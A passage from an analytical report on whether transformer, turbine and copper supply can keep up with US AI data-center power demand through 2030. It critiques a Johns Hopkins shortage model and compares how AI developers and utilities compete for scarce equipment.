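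Fixed ratios convert growth in generation and data center load into demand for new equipment. Each gigawatt of new generation requires 5.67 GVA of grid transformers: 1.1 at the power plant, 2.25 on the transmission network and 2.32 on local distribution networks. Data centers also need 1.25 GVA of their own transformers per gigawatt of load, and 1.37 GVA of uninterruptible power supplies (UPS) per gigawatt of computing load.

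In the baseline, general electricity demand grows 1.8 percent a year, and the country has 33 million electric vehicles by 2030. Developers finish every data center now under construction, 75 percent of those in advanced planning and 10 percent of those in early planning. In the high-growth case, general demand grows 2.8 percent a year, and the country has 42 million electric vehicles by 2030. Developers finish every data center now under construction or in advanced planning, and 30 percent of those in early planning.

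Yao and Dvorkin then convert GVA into tons of metal, using typical material lists for each type of equipment. UPS systems contain 70 tons of copper per GVA, about as much as conventional transformers, while solar inverters contain 370 tons and the converters in newer wind turbines contain 519.

The supply of metal comes from EXIOBASE, a database of transactions between industries around the world. To trace the metal that goes into electrical machinery, the model adds up what manufacturers buy, what their suppliers buy, and so on up the chain:

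I + A + A² + A³ + …

I stands for the finished products and the matrix A for the inputs each product requires. EXIOBASE has no separate category for transformers and power electronics, so Yao and Dvorkin assign them 4.6 percent of the flows for electrical machinery, based on a US survey of manufacturers. They convert dollars into tons using trade data on the price per ton. In each year, the equipment that manufacturers produce cannot contain more tons of any metal than the calculated supply.

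When a metal runs short, the model first builds bundles that contain every type of equipment in fixed proportions. Any remaining metal goes to grid transformers, then to equipment for solar, wind and batteries, and finally to data centers and vehicle chargers.

### Shortfalls from 2027 to 2030

The model shows no shortage in 2025 or 2026. Copper runs short in 2027, when the baseline shortfall is 35.7 GVA, or 7.1 percent. That year, data centers lack 5.8 GVA of transformers, or 49.5 percent of what they need, and 11.9 GVA of UPS systems, or 64.8 percent. Grid transformers run short only in 2030, and only with high growth.

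| Case in 2030 | Shortfall, all equipment | Shortfall, grid transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 120.3 GVA (16.0%) | None |
| High growth | 269.6 GVA (28.5%) | 107.3 GVA (14.5%) |
| High growth, shorter equipment lives | 274.1 GVA (28.6%) | 92.7 GVA (12.6%) |
| High growth, trade disruption | 342.6 GVA (36.2%) | 184.7 GVA (25.0%) |
| High growth, dynamic transformer rating | 193.9 GVA (22.3%) | 33.4 GVA (5.0%) |

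Shorter lives reduce the transformer shortfall in 2030 because more of the old units would already have failed and been replaced before 2025.

The study's 28.5 percent shortfall covers all equipment, including transformers. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) and *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) misreport it as a shortage of up to 30 percent in equipment other than transformers. Excluding grid transformers, the high-growth shortfall is 162 GVA out of 208, or 78 percent.

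Both articles also report that data centers could cause up to two-thirds of the shortfall. Data centers' own equipment makes up only 17.9 GVA of the baseline's 120.3 GVA in 2030, or 15 percent, so the two-thirds figure must mean something else. It may describe an earlier year, since data centers and vehicle chargers together account for about three-quarters of the 2029 shortfall in the high-growth case. It could also include the power plants and grid transformers that data centers will need.

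Dvorkin told Trapnell that transformer shortages are likely by 2030 even without the fastest growth in demand. The model's baseline shows no shortage of grid transformers, so he may have been thinking of limits the model leaves out, such as factory capacity.

### A shortage that the model misses

Buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer in 2025, but the model shows no shortage of any equipment that year, with makers using only 73 percent of the copper available to them. The real shortage came from too few winders, ovens and test bays, and the model has no limits on any of these.

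Yao and Dvorkin acknowledge this gap and warn that real supply could be tighter than their results. They used metals as a proxy because manufacturers keep data on factory output private. An earlier paper by Yao, Bernstein and Dvorkin (2025), *Generation Expansion Planning with Upstream Supply Chain Constraints*, constrained supply more directly by including production limits and lead times in a plan for new power plants. A similar model for transformers would need the private factory data.

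The model's first shortage also depends on baseline demand for equipment nearly doubling in one year, from 254 GVA in 2026 to 504 GVA in 2027. Replacement can't explain the jump, because old equipment fails gradually. Growth scenarios don't usually rise that fast either, so the jump may come from the way the model joins historical data to its projections. If demand rose smoothly to the same level in 2030, copper would probably not run short until after 2027.

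Some of the ratios are probably too high for AI campuses. They imply that a gigawatt of new generation supplying a gigawatt of data centers requires 6.92 GVA of transformers, with 5.67 GVA on the grid and 1.25 GVA in the data centers. The example campus described earlier needs about 4.1 GVA, including the transformers at its power plant. Most of the difference is the 2.32 GVA for local distribution networks, which a campus connected directly to a transmission line doesn't use. Excluding that capacity reduces the total to 4.6 GVA.

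A more precise method would count the transformers in grid plans. NREL's *Informing Transmission Supply Chain Needs from National Transmission Studies* shows ways to do this for power transformers and other components. Such a count could distinguish a data center campus with its own substation from a new housing estate, but forecasting the shortfall would still require a separate estimate of how many transformers factories can build.

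### Is copper really the limit?

In their model, Yao and Dvorkin put the supply of copper to makers of this equipment at about 9,200 tons a year. That is about half a percent of the roughly 1.7 million tons of refined copper the United States uses annually.

That figure does not fit the model's own output. In the high-growth case, makers produce 631.5 GVA of grid transformers in 2030. At 66.1 tons of copper per GVA, these contain:

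631.5 × 66.1 = 41,700 tons

The transformers alone contain about four and a half times the reported supply. The mismatch is smaller for steel, with 650,000 tons in the transformers and 564,000 tons in the reported flow. According to the study's methods section, the model compares tons required with tons available, which should rule out both results.

If the model really limited makers to 9,200 tons of copper, they could build at most 139 GVA of transformers a year. But in the model they meet demand for 238 GVA of equipment in 2025 and have copper left over. The model must therefore use a larger copper supply than the reported flow, or different amounts of copper per GVA. Yao and Dvorkin have published their data and code, so other researchers can find the cause. Until someone does, the year copper runs short and the exact size of the shortfalls are unreliable.

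The larger figure, 41,700 tons of copper, is only about 2.5 percent of US copper use. Filling the high-growth gap in grid transformers would take another 7,100 tons, or 0.4 percent. Filling the baseline shortfall in 2030 would take about 47,000 tons, or less than 3 percent, and nearly 90 percent of that would go into solar and wind equipment. The missing data-center equipment would take about 2,200 tons.

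Higher prices would probably draw this copper away from other users. A 300 MVA transformer contains about 20 tons of copper by the model's figures. At an assumed $12,000 a ton, the copper costs $240,000, or 4 percent of the price of a $6 million transformer. If the price of copper doubled, the transformer would cost 4 percent more, which a buyer facing a three-year wait would pay. Plumbers and appliance makers can often switch to plastic or aluminum, so they would give up copper first.

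The model can't show this response because it holds equipment makers' share of metal fixed. Yao and Dvorkin tested shares from 4.15 to 4.99 percent, the range in survey data from 2012 to 2021, before the AI boom. The highest share gives makers only 8 percent more metal than the central estimate. If copper supply increases by more than 8 percent, steel becomes the limit by 2030.

Steel is a more serious concern, but the model treats all of it as one material. A shortage of grain-oriented steel could stop a transformer factory even if the country had plenty of ordinary steel, and the model would not show that shortage.

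The model also leaves out recycled metal. A retired transformer contains about as much copper as its replacement needs, so with full recycling, replacing transformers would require almost no newly mined copper. Core steel is harder to reuse because remelting destroys its crystal alignment.

Scarce materials can still raise costs. *The impacts of material supply availability on a transitioning electric power sector* (Qiu, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) models a shift to low-carbon power in which prices can respond to shortages. In the model, material limits cut investment by 21.4 percent and raised prices by 33.8 to 71.2 percent. Solar and wind equipment uses much more metal per gigawatt than a gas plant, so these results probably overstate the effect on a campus with its own gas turbines.

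### Why data centers run short first

The large gaps for data centers in 2027 result from the order in which the model allocates metal. The 49.5 percent gap leaves 5.9 GVA of data-center transformers, enough for 4.7 GW of load at the model's ratio of 1.25 GVA per GW. The remaining UPS systems, divided by their own ratio, also come to 4.7 GW, as do the vehicle chargers.

All three stop at 4.7 GW because no complete bundles are left in the model. The bundles give every type of equipment a fixed share, and data centers and vehicle chargers rank last for any remaining metal. In 2030 the same calculation gives 5.6 to 5.7 GW for each of the three. The UPS gap in 2027 is larger than the transformer gap mainly because data centers also have to replace many old UPS systems.

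The bundles make little sense for an individual AI campus. Each contains wind converters, solar inverters, vehicle chargers and data-center equipment, but a data center with a gas plant doesn't need the first three. A limit of 4.7 GW in 2027 would also be far below other forecasts. Even Wood Mackenzie's slower scenario has US data centers adding an average of about 18 GW a year through 2030.

Dvorkin expects the real market to work the other way. He told Tuddenham that transformers will go first to "whoever can pay the highest premium". To fill both data-center gaps in 2027, makers would need about 2,460 tons of copper, as much as the model uses in 37 GVA of grid transformers. If data centers were supplied first, they could get all they needed, and the shortage would move to utilities and their other customers. The total shortfall would remain, but it would be a poor guide to how much AI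 capacity developers could build.

### Trade disruption and dynamic transformer rating

In the trade-disruption case, countries outside the main US alliances and trade agreements supply 70 percent less metal. The shortfall in grid transformers rises from 107.3 to 184.7 GVA, while the shortfall in other equipment hardly changes.

The case assumes that Canada and Mexico remain reliable suppliers, and about 61 percent of the copper in the model comes from the United States in 2030. The case also affects only metals. Most US power transformers are imported as finished units, so restricting those imports would do more damage, and sooner, than the same restrictions on raw copper.

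Dynamic transformer rating lets utilities put more load on the transformers they already have. The standard rating is the load that a transformer can carry continuously at a standard air temperature without overheating its insulation. On a cold day it can safely carry more. It can also exceed its rating for a short peak, because the oil takes hours to warm up. Sensors measure the load and temperature, and software calculates how much the transformer can carry before the hottest part of its windings reaches its temperature limit.

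Yao and Dvorkin assume that this would reduce the need for new transformers by 10 percent. In the high-growth case, that assumption alone lowers both demand for grid transformers and the shortfall by 73.9 GVA, leaving a shortfall of 33.4 GVA.

A saving of 10 percent is probably too optimistic where data centers drive the growth. Dynamic rating works best when demand follows a daily cycle that gives the transformer time to cool. AI data centers often run close to full load around the clock, and their cooling systems need the most power on hot days. A new campus or power plant also needs its own transformers, even if existing ones elsewhere have spare capacity. Dynamic rating can help most at utility substations, where it could let a utility postpone a purchase and leave a factory slot for another buyer.

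### RAND's count of planned power plants

A June 2026 study of energy supply chains by the research organization RAND identifies the electrical equipment that AI data centers need, the weak points in its supply, and how those weak points affect the grid's ability to meet AI demand by 2030. RAND warns that more than half of North America faces a substantial risk of energy shortfalls within five to ten years, and it attributes the rise in demand to data centers, electrification and industrial growth together.

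According to TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?*, RAND also estimates that developers plan to add 300 GW of generating capacity by 2030, with 151 GW on the grid side of the meter and 149 GW on the customer's side. These are nameplate figures, the most the plants could produce. RAND then reduces them to account for unfinished projects, retirements of old plants, reliability and other factors.

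The 149 GW on the customer's side exceeds the roughly 111 GW of turbines that GE Vernova, the largest turbine maker, expects to build for the whole world between mid-2026 and the end of 2030. Customers can also use engines, fuel cells, batteries and solar panels, but if gas turbines make up most of the 149 GW, developers will finish much of it late or not at all.

RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* treats equipment as one of several obstacles. It recommends better federal planning and permitting, faster and more transparent grid connections, wider use of technologies that raise the capacity of existing lines, and emergency use of supplemental generation and demand response. It concludes that such reforms could substantially increase the power available for AI if policymakers act quickly. Most of them would help even projects that already have their equipment. Getting more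 from existing lines could also reduce how many transformers utilities need to buy.

### The case that supply can keep pace

The optimistic case starts with how much power AI will need. S&P Global reports that *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, estimates that US AI demand will rise from 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030, or over 5 percent of the country's generating capacity. That is an increase of about 45 GW, less than a sixth of the capacity of the planned plants RAND counted.

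Developers would need to deliver only 15 percent of the 300 GW to cover AI if the new plants supplied nothing else. Covering the increase forecast for all data centers would take 29 percent using Wood Mackenzie's figure of 86 GW, or 40 percent using S&P Global's 119 GW. The true requirement is higher because new plants also have to replace old ones and serve other customers, and because solar and wind farms usually produce much less than their nameplate capacity.

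Demand itself is hard to predict. Epoch AI forecasts the power needs of the largest training runs from the amount of computation, the efficiency of the chips and the length of the run:

power = computation ÷ (computation per unit of energy × duration)

Developers have been making training runs 26 to 50 percent longer each year, which reduces the power needed by spreading the computation over more time. Epoch AI expects this growth to slow to 10 to 20 percent a year. At the midpoints of those ranges, a run of a given size would need about twice as much power after four years as it would have under the old trend. But developers might respond by using less computation than planned, and so less power. The forecast also covers only the largest training runs, while a growing number of data centers mainly serve users.

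Most optimists look first to natural gas for new supply. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* argues that the country is technically able to expand gas production, pipelines and power plants fast enough, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory. This argument is more convincing for gas and pipelines than for power plants, because the major turbine makers have sold most of their output through 2030. New permitting rules could help customers with reserved turbines put them to use sooner, but they can't increase the supply of turbine blades.

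Solar plants can be built without waiting for gas turbines. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* describes how market prices attract new plants in Texas, where maximum solar output rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025. Developers can also tell from prices when they have built too much of one kind of plant. As solar expanded, the value of power at 1 p.m. fell from 93 percent to 39 percent of the value in the most expensive hour.

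The Texas figures describe output at midday, but AI data centers also run at night. If solar farms produce a quarter of their maximum output on average, 4 GW of solar supplies as much energy as a 1 GW gas plant running constantly. At the Johns Hopkins model's ratios, the solar farms would need 4.4 GVA of step-up transformers and 5.4 GVA of inverters, not counting equipment for batteries. The gas plant would need 1.1 GVA of step-up transformers. Replacing turbines with solar therefore increases demand for transformers.

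Flexible demand needs the least new equipment. Power systems must have enough capacity for the few hours when demand is highest, so much of that capacity is idle the rest of the year. A data center that could switch to batteries or cut its computing during those hours might connect without a new power plant. For the example campus, that would remove the need for 1.2 GVA of step-up transformers and all the gas turbines. The campus would still need 2.9 GVA of transformers in its substation and beside its buildings, and a grid connection with enough capacity.

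### Why the forecasts disagree

Niskanen Center's *The Arithmetic of Availability* reaches a much bleaker conclusion from the same national totals. It starts from the record peak of 760 GW in the lower 48 states on July 29, 2025, and concludes that the country is on track to fall short in 2030 both in the power available at the peak and in total energy. The 45 GW increase in AI demand is about 6 percent of that record. Whether it requires 45 GW of new capacity depends largely on how much data centers can cut their demand at the peak.

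CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* assumes that electricity is the tightest limit on US computing capacity. It judges sources of power by how soon a data center can use them, so a plant that opens in 2032 is too late for a campus due in 2029, even if the country eventually has plenty of power. Location also matters, because spare capacity in one region may not help a campus in another.

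The most important disagreement is over how quickly supply responds to high prices. The Johns Hopkins model allows almost no response, so any growth in demand beyond a fixed share of metal becomes a shortage. The optimists assume that high prices will bring in new supply, and for copper they are probably right, because traders can redirect metal within months. Transformer supply responds much more slowly, because a new factory usually opens three years after it is approved. One approved in early 2027 would open around the start of 2030, leaving less than a year to supply equipment for data centers due by the end of that year.

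## Whether AI developers can outbid utilities for scarce equipment

AI developers could pay several times today's prices for turbines and transformers and still lose less than they would by waiting for delivery. But manufacturers mostly sell places in a queue instead of auctioning their output. They have already sold most of the large turbines they expect to build through 2030. Developers have so far gained more by securing equipment early than by bidding high.

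### What delay costs an AI developer

Newkirk and colleagues put a price on delay by adding the value of idle chips to the cost of electricity. The usual measure, the levelized cost, divides everything a power system costs over its life by all the electricity it delivers, with later years counting for less. Their speed-adjusted version also includes the rent that the data center's chips could have earned before the power arrived:

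adjusted cost = Σ [(Cₜ + Oₜ + Lₜ) / (1 + r)^(t + 0.5)] ÷ Σ [Eₜ / (1 + r)^(t + 0.5)]

For each year t, C is the capital cost, O the operating cost and E the electricity delivered. The discount rate r is 7 percent. L, the lost rent, is the number of chips times the hours they sit idle times the rental price, which the study sets at $2.40 an hour for an H100.

An H100 and its share of the cooling use about one kilowatt on average, so each kilowatt-hour brings in about $2.40 of rent. In West Texas, a kilowatt-hour from off-grid solar panels and batteries costs 27 cents. For a site that draws 100 MW on average for 25 years, each year of waiting adds roughly 25 cents to the adjusted cost of a kilowatt-hour, nearly as much as the electricity itself costs.

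In the model, solar plants with batteries take two years to build, gas plants take four, and grid connections take two and a half to five, depending on the state. The grid is usually cheapest before counting lost rent. With lost rent included, solar and batteries that supply direct current are cheapest in 85 percent of US locations, and the grid in the other 15 percent. If gas plants take only three years, solar is cheapest in 55 percent of locations, gas in 35 percent and the grid in 9 percent.

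The study's case for speed is stronger than its ranking of technologies. It assumes that developers can easily get land and direct-current equipment, although some of the protective devices are not yet on the market. It estimates the wait for a grid connection from the queue for new power plants, because data on large customers are scarce. Its four-year figure for gas also depends on turbines arriving within 36 months, but a developer who orders a heavy-duty turbine from GE Vernova today will probably wait until 2031.

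The study's example facility has 100,000 H100s and needs up to 131 MW. A month has about 730 hours, so each month of delay costs:

100,000 × 730 × $2.40 = $175 million

At Wood Mackenzie's forecast price of $600 per kilowatt, 131 MW of turbines costs $79 million. Doubling that price would cost the developer the same amount as two weeks of delay. NextEra's chief executive quoted $2,400 per kilowatt for the whole power plant, and doubling that price would cost the same as eight weeks of delay.

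The result depends on what an hour of computing is worth. Newkirk and colleagues test prices from $1 to $4. A more cautious measure is the capital cost of an idle building at Abilene, which is $65 million a month. That building has nearly the same computing load as the example facility.

| Value of computing | Cost of a month's delay | Delay that costs as much as doubling the turbine price | Delay that costs as much as doubling the plant price |
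|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 per GPU-hour | $292 million | 8 days | 1.1 months |
| $2.40 per GPU-hour | $175 million | 14 days | 1.8 months |
| $1.00 per GPU-hour | $73 million | 33 days | 4.3 months |
| Abilene's capital cost | $65 million | 37 days | 4.8 months |

Rent overstates profit because it also has to cover the chips, the building and the staff. A developer who expects a long delay can postpone buying chips, or send them to another site that has power. Chips bought later may also be better. The $175 million is therefore a reasonable estimate for a finished building full of chips, but too high for a project that hasn't been built.

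Even the lowest figure in the table is far more than a power plant can earn by selling the same capacity to the grid. PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, pays plants to be available in future years. *Capacity Markets for Large Loads under Supply-Chain Constraints* (Liu and Mays, 2026) gives the cap on these payments as $8,250 per megawatt per month. At that price, 131 MW earns $1.1 million a month. The plant also earns money from the electricity it sells, but not enough to make up the difference.

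### Who has bought turbines and transformers

Utilities and other traditional customers still hold most of the turbine queue. GE Vernova (2026) reported in April that about 20 percent of its gigawatts under contract explicitly supported data centers. The share was the same in July, when the company had about 100 turbine customers in 26 countries (GE Vernova, 2026). The total under contract grew by 16 GW between April and July, so traditional customers probably took most of the added capacity too.

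GE Vernova's 20 percent figure understates AI demand, because the company counts a utility that buys a turbine to serve a data center as a traditional customer. The figure also covers the company's whole worldwide queue, including older contracts. *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (Womack, 2026) reports that Jessica Jensen, a regional sales executive at Siemens Energy, told a US gas conference in April that data-center developers accounted for the bulk of her company's new turbine orders. The two accounts can both be right if data centers are a much larger part of recent US orders than of the global queue.

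Data centers are buying a growing share of GE Vernova's grid equipment. In 2025 they directly ordered more than $2 billion of it, over three times the 2024 total, according to GE Vernova (2026). They ordered another $2.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $2.7 billion in the second, together about 38 percent of the $13.4 billion in orders that the company's electrification business received in those six months.

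Most of the first-quarter orders were for substation equipment outside the data center. Strazik said the company usually sells about $300 million of equipment per gigawatt. At that rate, half a year's orders would serve about 17 GW of data centers, although some customers may have bought more per gigawatt.

Often one company buys the turbine and another uses the power, as at Abilene. Microsoft will get power in West Texas from turbines that the oil company Chevron reserved before it had a customer for the power.

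On January 28, 2025, Chevron and the investment firm Engine No. 1 announced that they had a slot reservation for seven of GE Vernova's large 7HA turbines. They named three broad US regions where the turbines might go, but no site. Journal of Petroleum Technology reported that deliveries would begin in late 2026. By April 2026, Chevron had ordered the turbines and was in exclusive talks with Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Oil & Gas Journal's *Chevron to build gas-fired West Texas power plant, supply Microsoft* reports that Microsoft signed a 20-year contract for 2.67 GW in June.

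Chevron held the reservation for about 17 months before it signed the power contract. The plant should start supplying electricity in 2028 and reach full output in 2031 (Blum, 2026, *How Chevron became the AI darling of Big Oil*). A developer who reserved a heavy-duty turbine from GE Vernova in June 2026 would probably not get power from it until 2032 or 2033. Microsoft gained about four years by signing with a company that had risked reserving turbines early.

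The project could still be delayed. Construction had not started in June, and Chevron planned to make its final investment decision by the end of 2026, according to Barchart.

### What a higher bid cannot buy

Developers who missed the early slots can't easily buy their way to the front of GE Vernova's queue, which reaches into 2031. In April, Siemens Energy was also booking orders for 2030 and 2031. A maker could deliver sooner to a new customer only by breaking a promise to an existing one, using a canceled slot or building more turbines.

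Price alone does not decide who gets a turbine. Prices have risen, but not by enough to clear the queue by making some customers drop out.

Turbine makers have good reasons not to sell every production slot to the highest bidder. They also earn money from decades of maintenance, so a utility that runs its turbines around the clock and expects to buy again offers them revenue beyond its next order. An AI company that wants a turbine only until it gets a grid connection offers less future business, unless it plans to keep the plant running afterward.

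Makers also want customers who can finish their projects. Jeff Gustavson, who runs Chevron's new-energy business, told Blum that both turbine makers and hyperscalers had sought out Chevron since the Microsoft deal because it had shown it could find a customer. A startup with as much money but no site, gas supply or contractor may be less attractive.

Technical specifications limit which transformers a developer can buy. A unit must match the voltage on both sides and be compatible with the site's foundation, cooling and protective equipment. It also needs the right impedance, its internal opposition to alternating current. If the impedance is too low, more current flows during a fault, possibly more than the breakers can interrupt. When two transformers run in parallel, the one with lower impedance relative to its rating takes more than its share of the load and can overheat. A developer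 who buys another project's transformer may therefore have to redesign the substation around it.

Only the utility can install equipment on its network. A new data center may require a larger substation, new transformers or stronger lines many miles away. The developer can offer to pay for this work, but the utility usually chooses the equipment, schedules the outages and owns the result. A developer that buys its own transformer early will still have to wait if the utility's transformer is late.

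Permission to connect to the grid can be as hard to get as equipment. Texas governor Greg Abbott temporarily froze new data-center connections to the grid in 2026, according to Blum. The Chevron project can go ahead because it supplies power to Microsoft directly rather than through the grid, so the freeze makes turbines more valuable to developers in Texas.

Some buyers don't want the earliest available turbine. Strazik says in *GE Vernova's Global Natural Gas Turbine Reservations and Order Backlog Grows* (Levin 2026) that many customers who signed in early 2026 needed a 2030 slot more than a 2029 one because of their construction schedules. He says the completion date of many projects depends more on contractors, permits and fuel supply than on the turbine. A turbine maker has an interest in saying so, but the customers' choice of later slots supports him. If those customers had paid more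 for an earlier turbine, it would have sat in storage.

### How utilities compete

Utilities have less to gain from fast delivery than AI developers do, but they have advantages as buyers, such as framework contracts that reserve factory slots years ahead.

A regulated utility can also pass on higher prices. Regulators normally let it recover the cost of a transformer from customers over the equipment's life and earn a return on its investment. Suppose a utility with one million customers buys ten large transformers a year and pays $9 million for each instead of $6 million, an extra $30 million a year. If depreciation, taxes and the return come to 10 percent of the investment each year, the first year's extra spending adds $3 million to annual bills, or $3 per customer. After ten years of such purchases, the increase is close to $30 per customer a year.

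Utilities can afford to bid for transformers, but they usually struggle to buy quickly. A utility may need competitive bids, approved suppliers and evidence that regulators will accept the expense. If the regulator later decides that the utility paid too much, shareholders bear the cost. An AI developer can agree to a high price within days because it answers only to its investors and lenders.

Most AI developers also depend on utilities for power. A developer who outbids a utility for a network transformer may end up with a campus that the utility can't supply, so both sometimes benefit if the utility gets the equipment first. Campuses with their own power plants depend less on utilities, so competition for turbines may be harsher than competition for transformers.

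### Reselling a place in the queue

A buyer who can't get an early slot from the maker can look for someone who already has one. Developers tried this during the turbine boom of 2000, and the possible gains are much larger now. If a utility has 131 MW of turbines due in 2028 and a developer would otherwise wait until 2031, the delay costs the developer:

36 months × $175 million = $6.3 billion

Even if the real loss is only a tenth of that, the developer could pay eight times the price of the turbines to take over the slot. The utility could use the money to buy batteries, keep an old plant running longer or order another turbine for later delivery.

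A turbine reservation is hard to sell because the contract typically gives the maker a say in any transfer, and the new site may need a different model or configuration. A regulated utility would also have to show that it could supply power reliably without the turbine. Its regulator might then give most of the gain to customers, leaving the company with extra risk and little profit.

An independent developer has more freedom. If its project loses its site or financing, its turbine reservation may be its most valuable asset, and it can merge with a stronger developer to move the turbine to a new project without a formal resale. Chevron simply kept its own reservation and chose the site later, so the turbines it had announced for three broad regions could go to West Texas.

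GE Vernova reports how many gigawatts of reservations become firm orders, but not how many are resold, so the size of the resale market is unknown. An active market would help some urgent projects, but it would also encourage companies to reserve slots they never intend to use, which would lengthen the queue for everyone else.

### When higher bids increase supply

Outbidding another customer doesn't increase the world's supply of transformers. If factories make 100 a year while utilities want 90 and AI developers want 30, then 20 orders have to wait however high the price goes. If developers buy all 30, utilities are left with 70.

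Doubling data centers' 20 percent share of GE Vernova's deliveries would give them about 13 GW more working turbine capacity by the end of 2030, without increasing the world's supply of turbines. The net gain for AI would be smaller, because the 13 GW would come from other customers, including some utilities that planned to sell the power to data centers.

High bids increase supply when they pay for new production, as the down payments from GE Vernova's turbine customers already do. The company also plans to raise its output of air-insulated switchgear from about 9,000 units in 2025 to 10,500 in 2026, helped by extra shifts and automation. Its Prolec GE subsidiary is spending $150 million to double production of medium-sized power transformers in Goldsboro, North Carolina, to 420 a year, according to Levin. Production in the new building could start in 2028.

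Other changes increase supply in one country by using factories elsewhere. Until early 2026, GE Vernova owned only half of Prolec GE, and the joint venture had the exclusive right to supply North America from its factories in the region. GE Vernova (2026) told investors that after buying the other half, it could also supply North America from factories in India and Turkey. In the first half of 2026, it took $800 million of US transformer orders for its global factories, which would be about 130 large transformers at $6 million each.

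This adds to the supply available to American buyers, but it adds to world supply only if those factories had unused capacity. Otherwise the transformers would have gone to buyers in India, Turkey or their export markets, who may find it harder to match US prices.

### Displaced buyers and household bills

Little direct evidence shows that AI developers are taking equipment away from utilities. GE Vernova's stable 20 percent share suggests that utilities have not lost their place in the turbine queue. The rapid growth in data centers' orders for electrical equipment is more worrying for utilities, but rising orders don't show that other buyers went without. Showing that would require records of utilities that sought a production slot and lost it to a higher bidder, and no public source collects them.

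Dvorkin, co-author of the Johns Hopkins model, told Trapnell that utilities have to outbid developers who can pay a premium for speed, and he expects households to pay that premium through their electricity bills. He adds that customers pay twice, because power plants need transformers too. Repairs also become more expensive, and old transformers fail more often when they stay in service too long.

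The mechanism is plausible, but the premium for transformers is probably a small part of the increase in bills. In the example above, a 50 percent price increase costs each customer $3 a year at first. A shortage of power plants can cost customers much more because it also raises the price of capacity from existing plants.

PJM shows how. Liu and Mays put the cost of new capacity there at $5,500 per megawatt per month and the amount PJM needs at about 181,000 MW. If scarcity pushes the price from $5,500 to the cap of $8,250, the extra cost is:

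181,000 × $2,750 × 12 = $6.0 billion a year

PJM's capacity auction for 2027–28 fell 6,623 MW short of its reliability requirement. Covering the shortfall would take about 8,300 MW of plants, because PJM discounts their capacity to allow for breakdowns. At $600 per kilowatt, the turbines for those plants would cost about $5 billion. One year at the higher price therefore costs more than the missing turbines, though much less than complete plants. Customers with fixed-price contracts avoid some of the increase, and most of the money goes to owners of existing plants.

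Forecasts of the total effect on bills are larger still. Newkirk and colleagues cite a report by Virginia's legislature that data-center infrastructure could add $37 a month to a typical household's bill, and a national projection of increases of up to 57 percent in some regions by 2030. Neither figure isolates the effect of the equipment shortage, because new lines and power plants would cost money even if every transformer arrived on time.

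### Proposals for sharing scarce capacity

The most popular proposal is to make data centers supply their own power. In the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, the White House promises to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers. Gustavson writes that Texas officials want developers to bring their own power. This can keep some costs off household bills, but a data center's own plant needs the same kinds of turbines and transformers as a utility's.

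Liu and Mays model this problem with two neighboring electricity markets, one based on PJM and the other on New York. Power companies and data centers in both markets draw on one limited supply of equipment. When that supply runs short, the value of each additional megawatt of equipment rises above its normal cost. The model divides the total in this way:

C + μ = P + γ

C is the normal cost of new capacity, and μ is the extra value scarcity gives the equipment. P is the market price of capacity, and γ is any additional amount a data center pays to build its own.

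If scarcity adds $4,000 per megawatt per month to the normal PJM cost of $5,500, new capacity costs $9,500. Without a price cap, the market price rises to $9,500 and γ is zero. Requiring data centers to build their own plants changes who orders the turbines but hardly changes the total cost or the amount built.

With the cap at $8,250 per megawatt per month, power companies can't recover the cost of a new plant, so they stop building. A data center that has to supply its own capacity pays the $1,250 that the cap leaves uncovered. For the 131 MW facility, that is about $164,000 a month, or roughly 0.1 percent of its chips' rental value. Under such a cap, requiring data centers to supply their own capacity can improve the overall result, because they pay the real cost of what they use.

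In the model, the requirement has no effect on overall welfare when the shortage is mild or moderate. Under a severe shortage with capped prices, it can bring a larger benefit than making data centers more flexible. But it can also draw equipment away from the neighboring market and prevent new plants from being built there, so households in one state would be better protected partly at the expense of households in another.

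These results illustrate the mechanism but don't forecast how large its effect will be. Liu and Mays set the equipment limit equal to PJM's recent capacity shortfall because they had no direct measure of factory output. They also gave the neighboring market less existing capacity than New York has so that any effect on it would be visible.

The model probably makes data centers too sensitive to price. It assumes that even the most valuable new data center gains $29,260 a month from each megawatt it connects, after its other costs. The facility in the Newkirk study could earn about $1.3 million in rent per megawatt, before paying for chips and other expenses. At the capped price, the model's data centers add only 72 percent of the load PJM forecast, but they would add 97 percent if they valued power ten times as highly. At that higher value, a requirement to build their own power plants would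 discourage few of them, and they would take more equipment from other buyers.

Liu and Mays also study a rule that rewards flexibility. If a data center agrees to cut its demand by 20 percent during shortages, the grid operator has to secure capacity for only the other 80 percent. For a 1 GW campus, that saves 200 MW of power plants and their turbines. In the model, this helps even in a mild shortage and takes almost nothing from the neighboring market. The model omits the cost of idle chips. At $2.40 per GPU-hour, turning off a fifth of the 100,000 chips for 50 hours a year would cost $2.4 million, less than half a day's rent for the whole facility.

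The grid operator also has to make sure the data center cuts its demand. PJM's current penalties were written for power plants that fail to deliver. Liu and Mays find that these penalties may be too weak for data centers, because a developer could save more by exaggerating its flexibility than it would expect to pay in fines.

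## Data centers designed to need less of the scarce equipment

A developer who can't get scarce equipment can sometimes design a campus that needs less of it. The most effective designs so far are simple. Developers leave out backup generators for training workloads, run many small generators instead of a few large turbines, or agree to cut demand when the grid is short of power. Direct-current distribution and solid-state transformers could eventually replace more equipment, but little of either is in use yet. With any of these designs, a gigawatt campus that draws its power from the grid still needs large substation transformers and high-voltage breakers.

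### Direct current at 800 volts

In a conventional data center, electricity goes through about six conversions between the campus's medium-voltage lines and a chip. NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* describes a chain in which the transformer performs one conversion and the UPS performs two. Power supplies in the rack then produce 54-volt DC, and converters on each computing tray lower the voltage in further steps.

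In NVIDIA's target design, one large converter turns medium-voltage AC directly into 800-volt DC. A converter beside the chip lowers that to about 12 volts, and a final one supplies the chip at less than one volt. Batteries connect to the DC side, so the design doesn't need the two UPS conversions.

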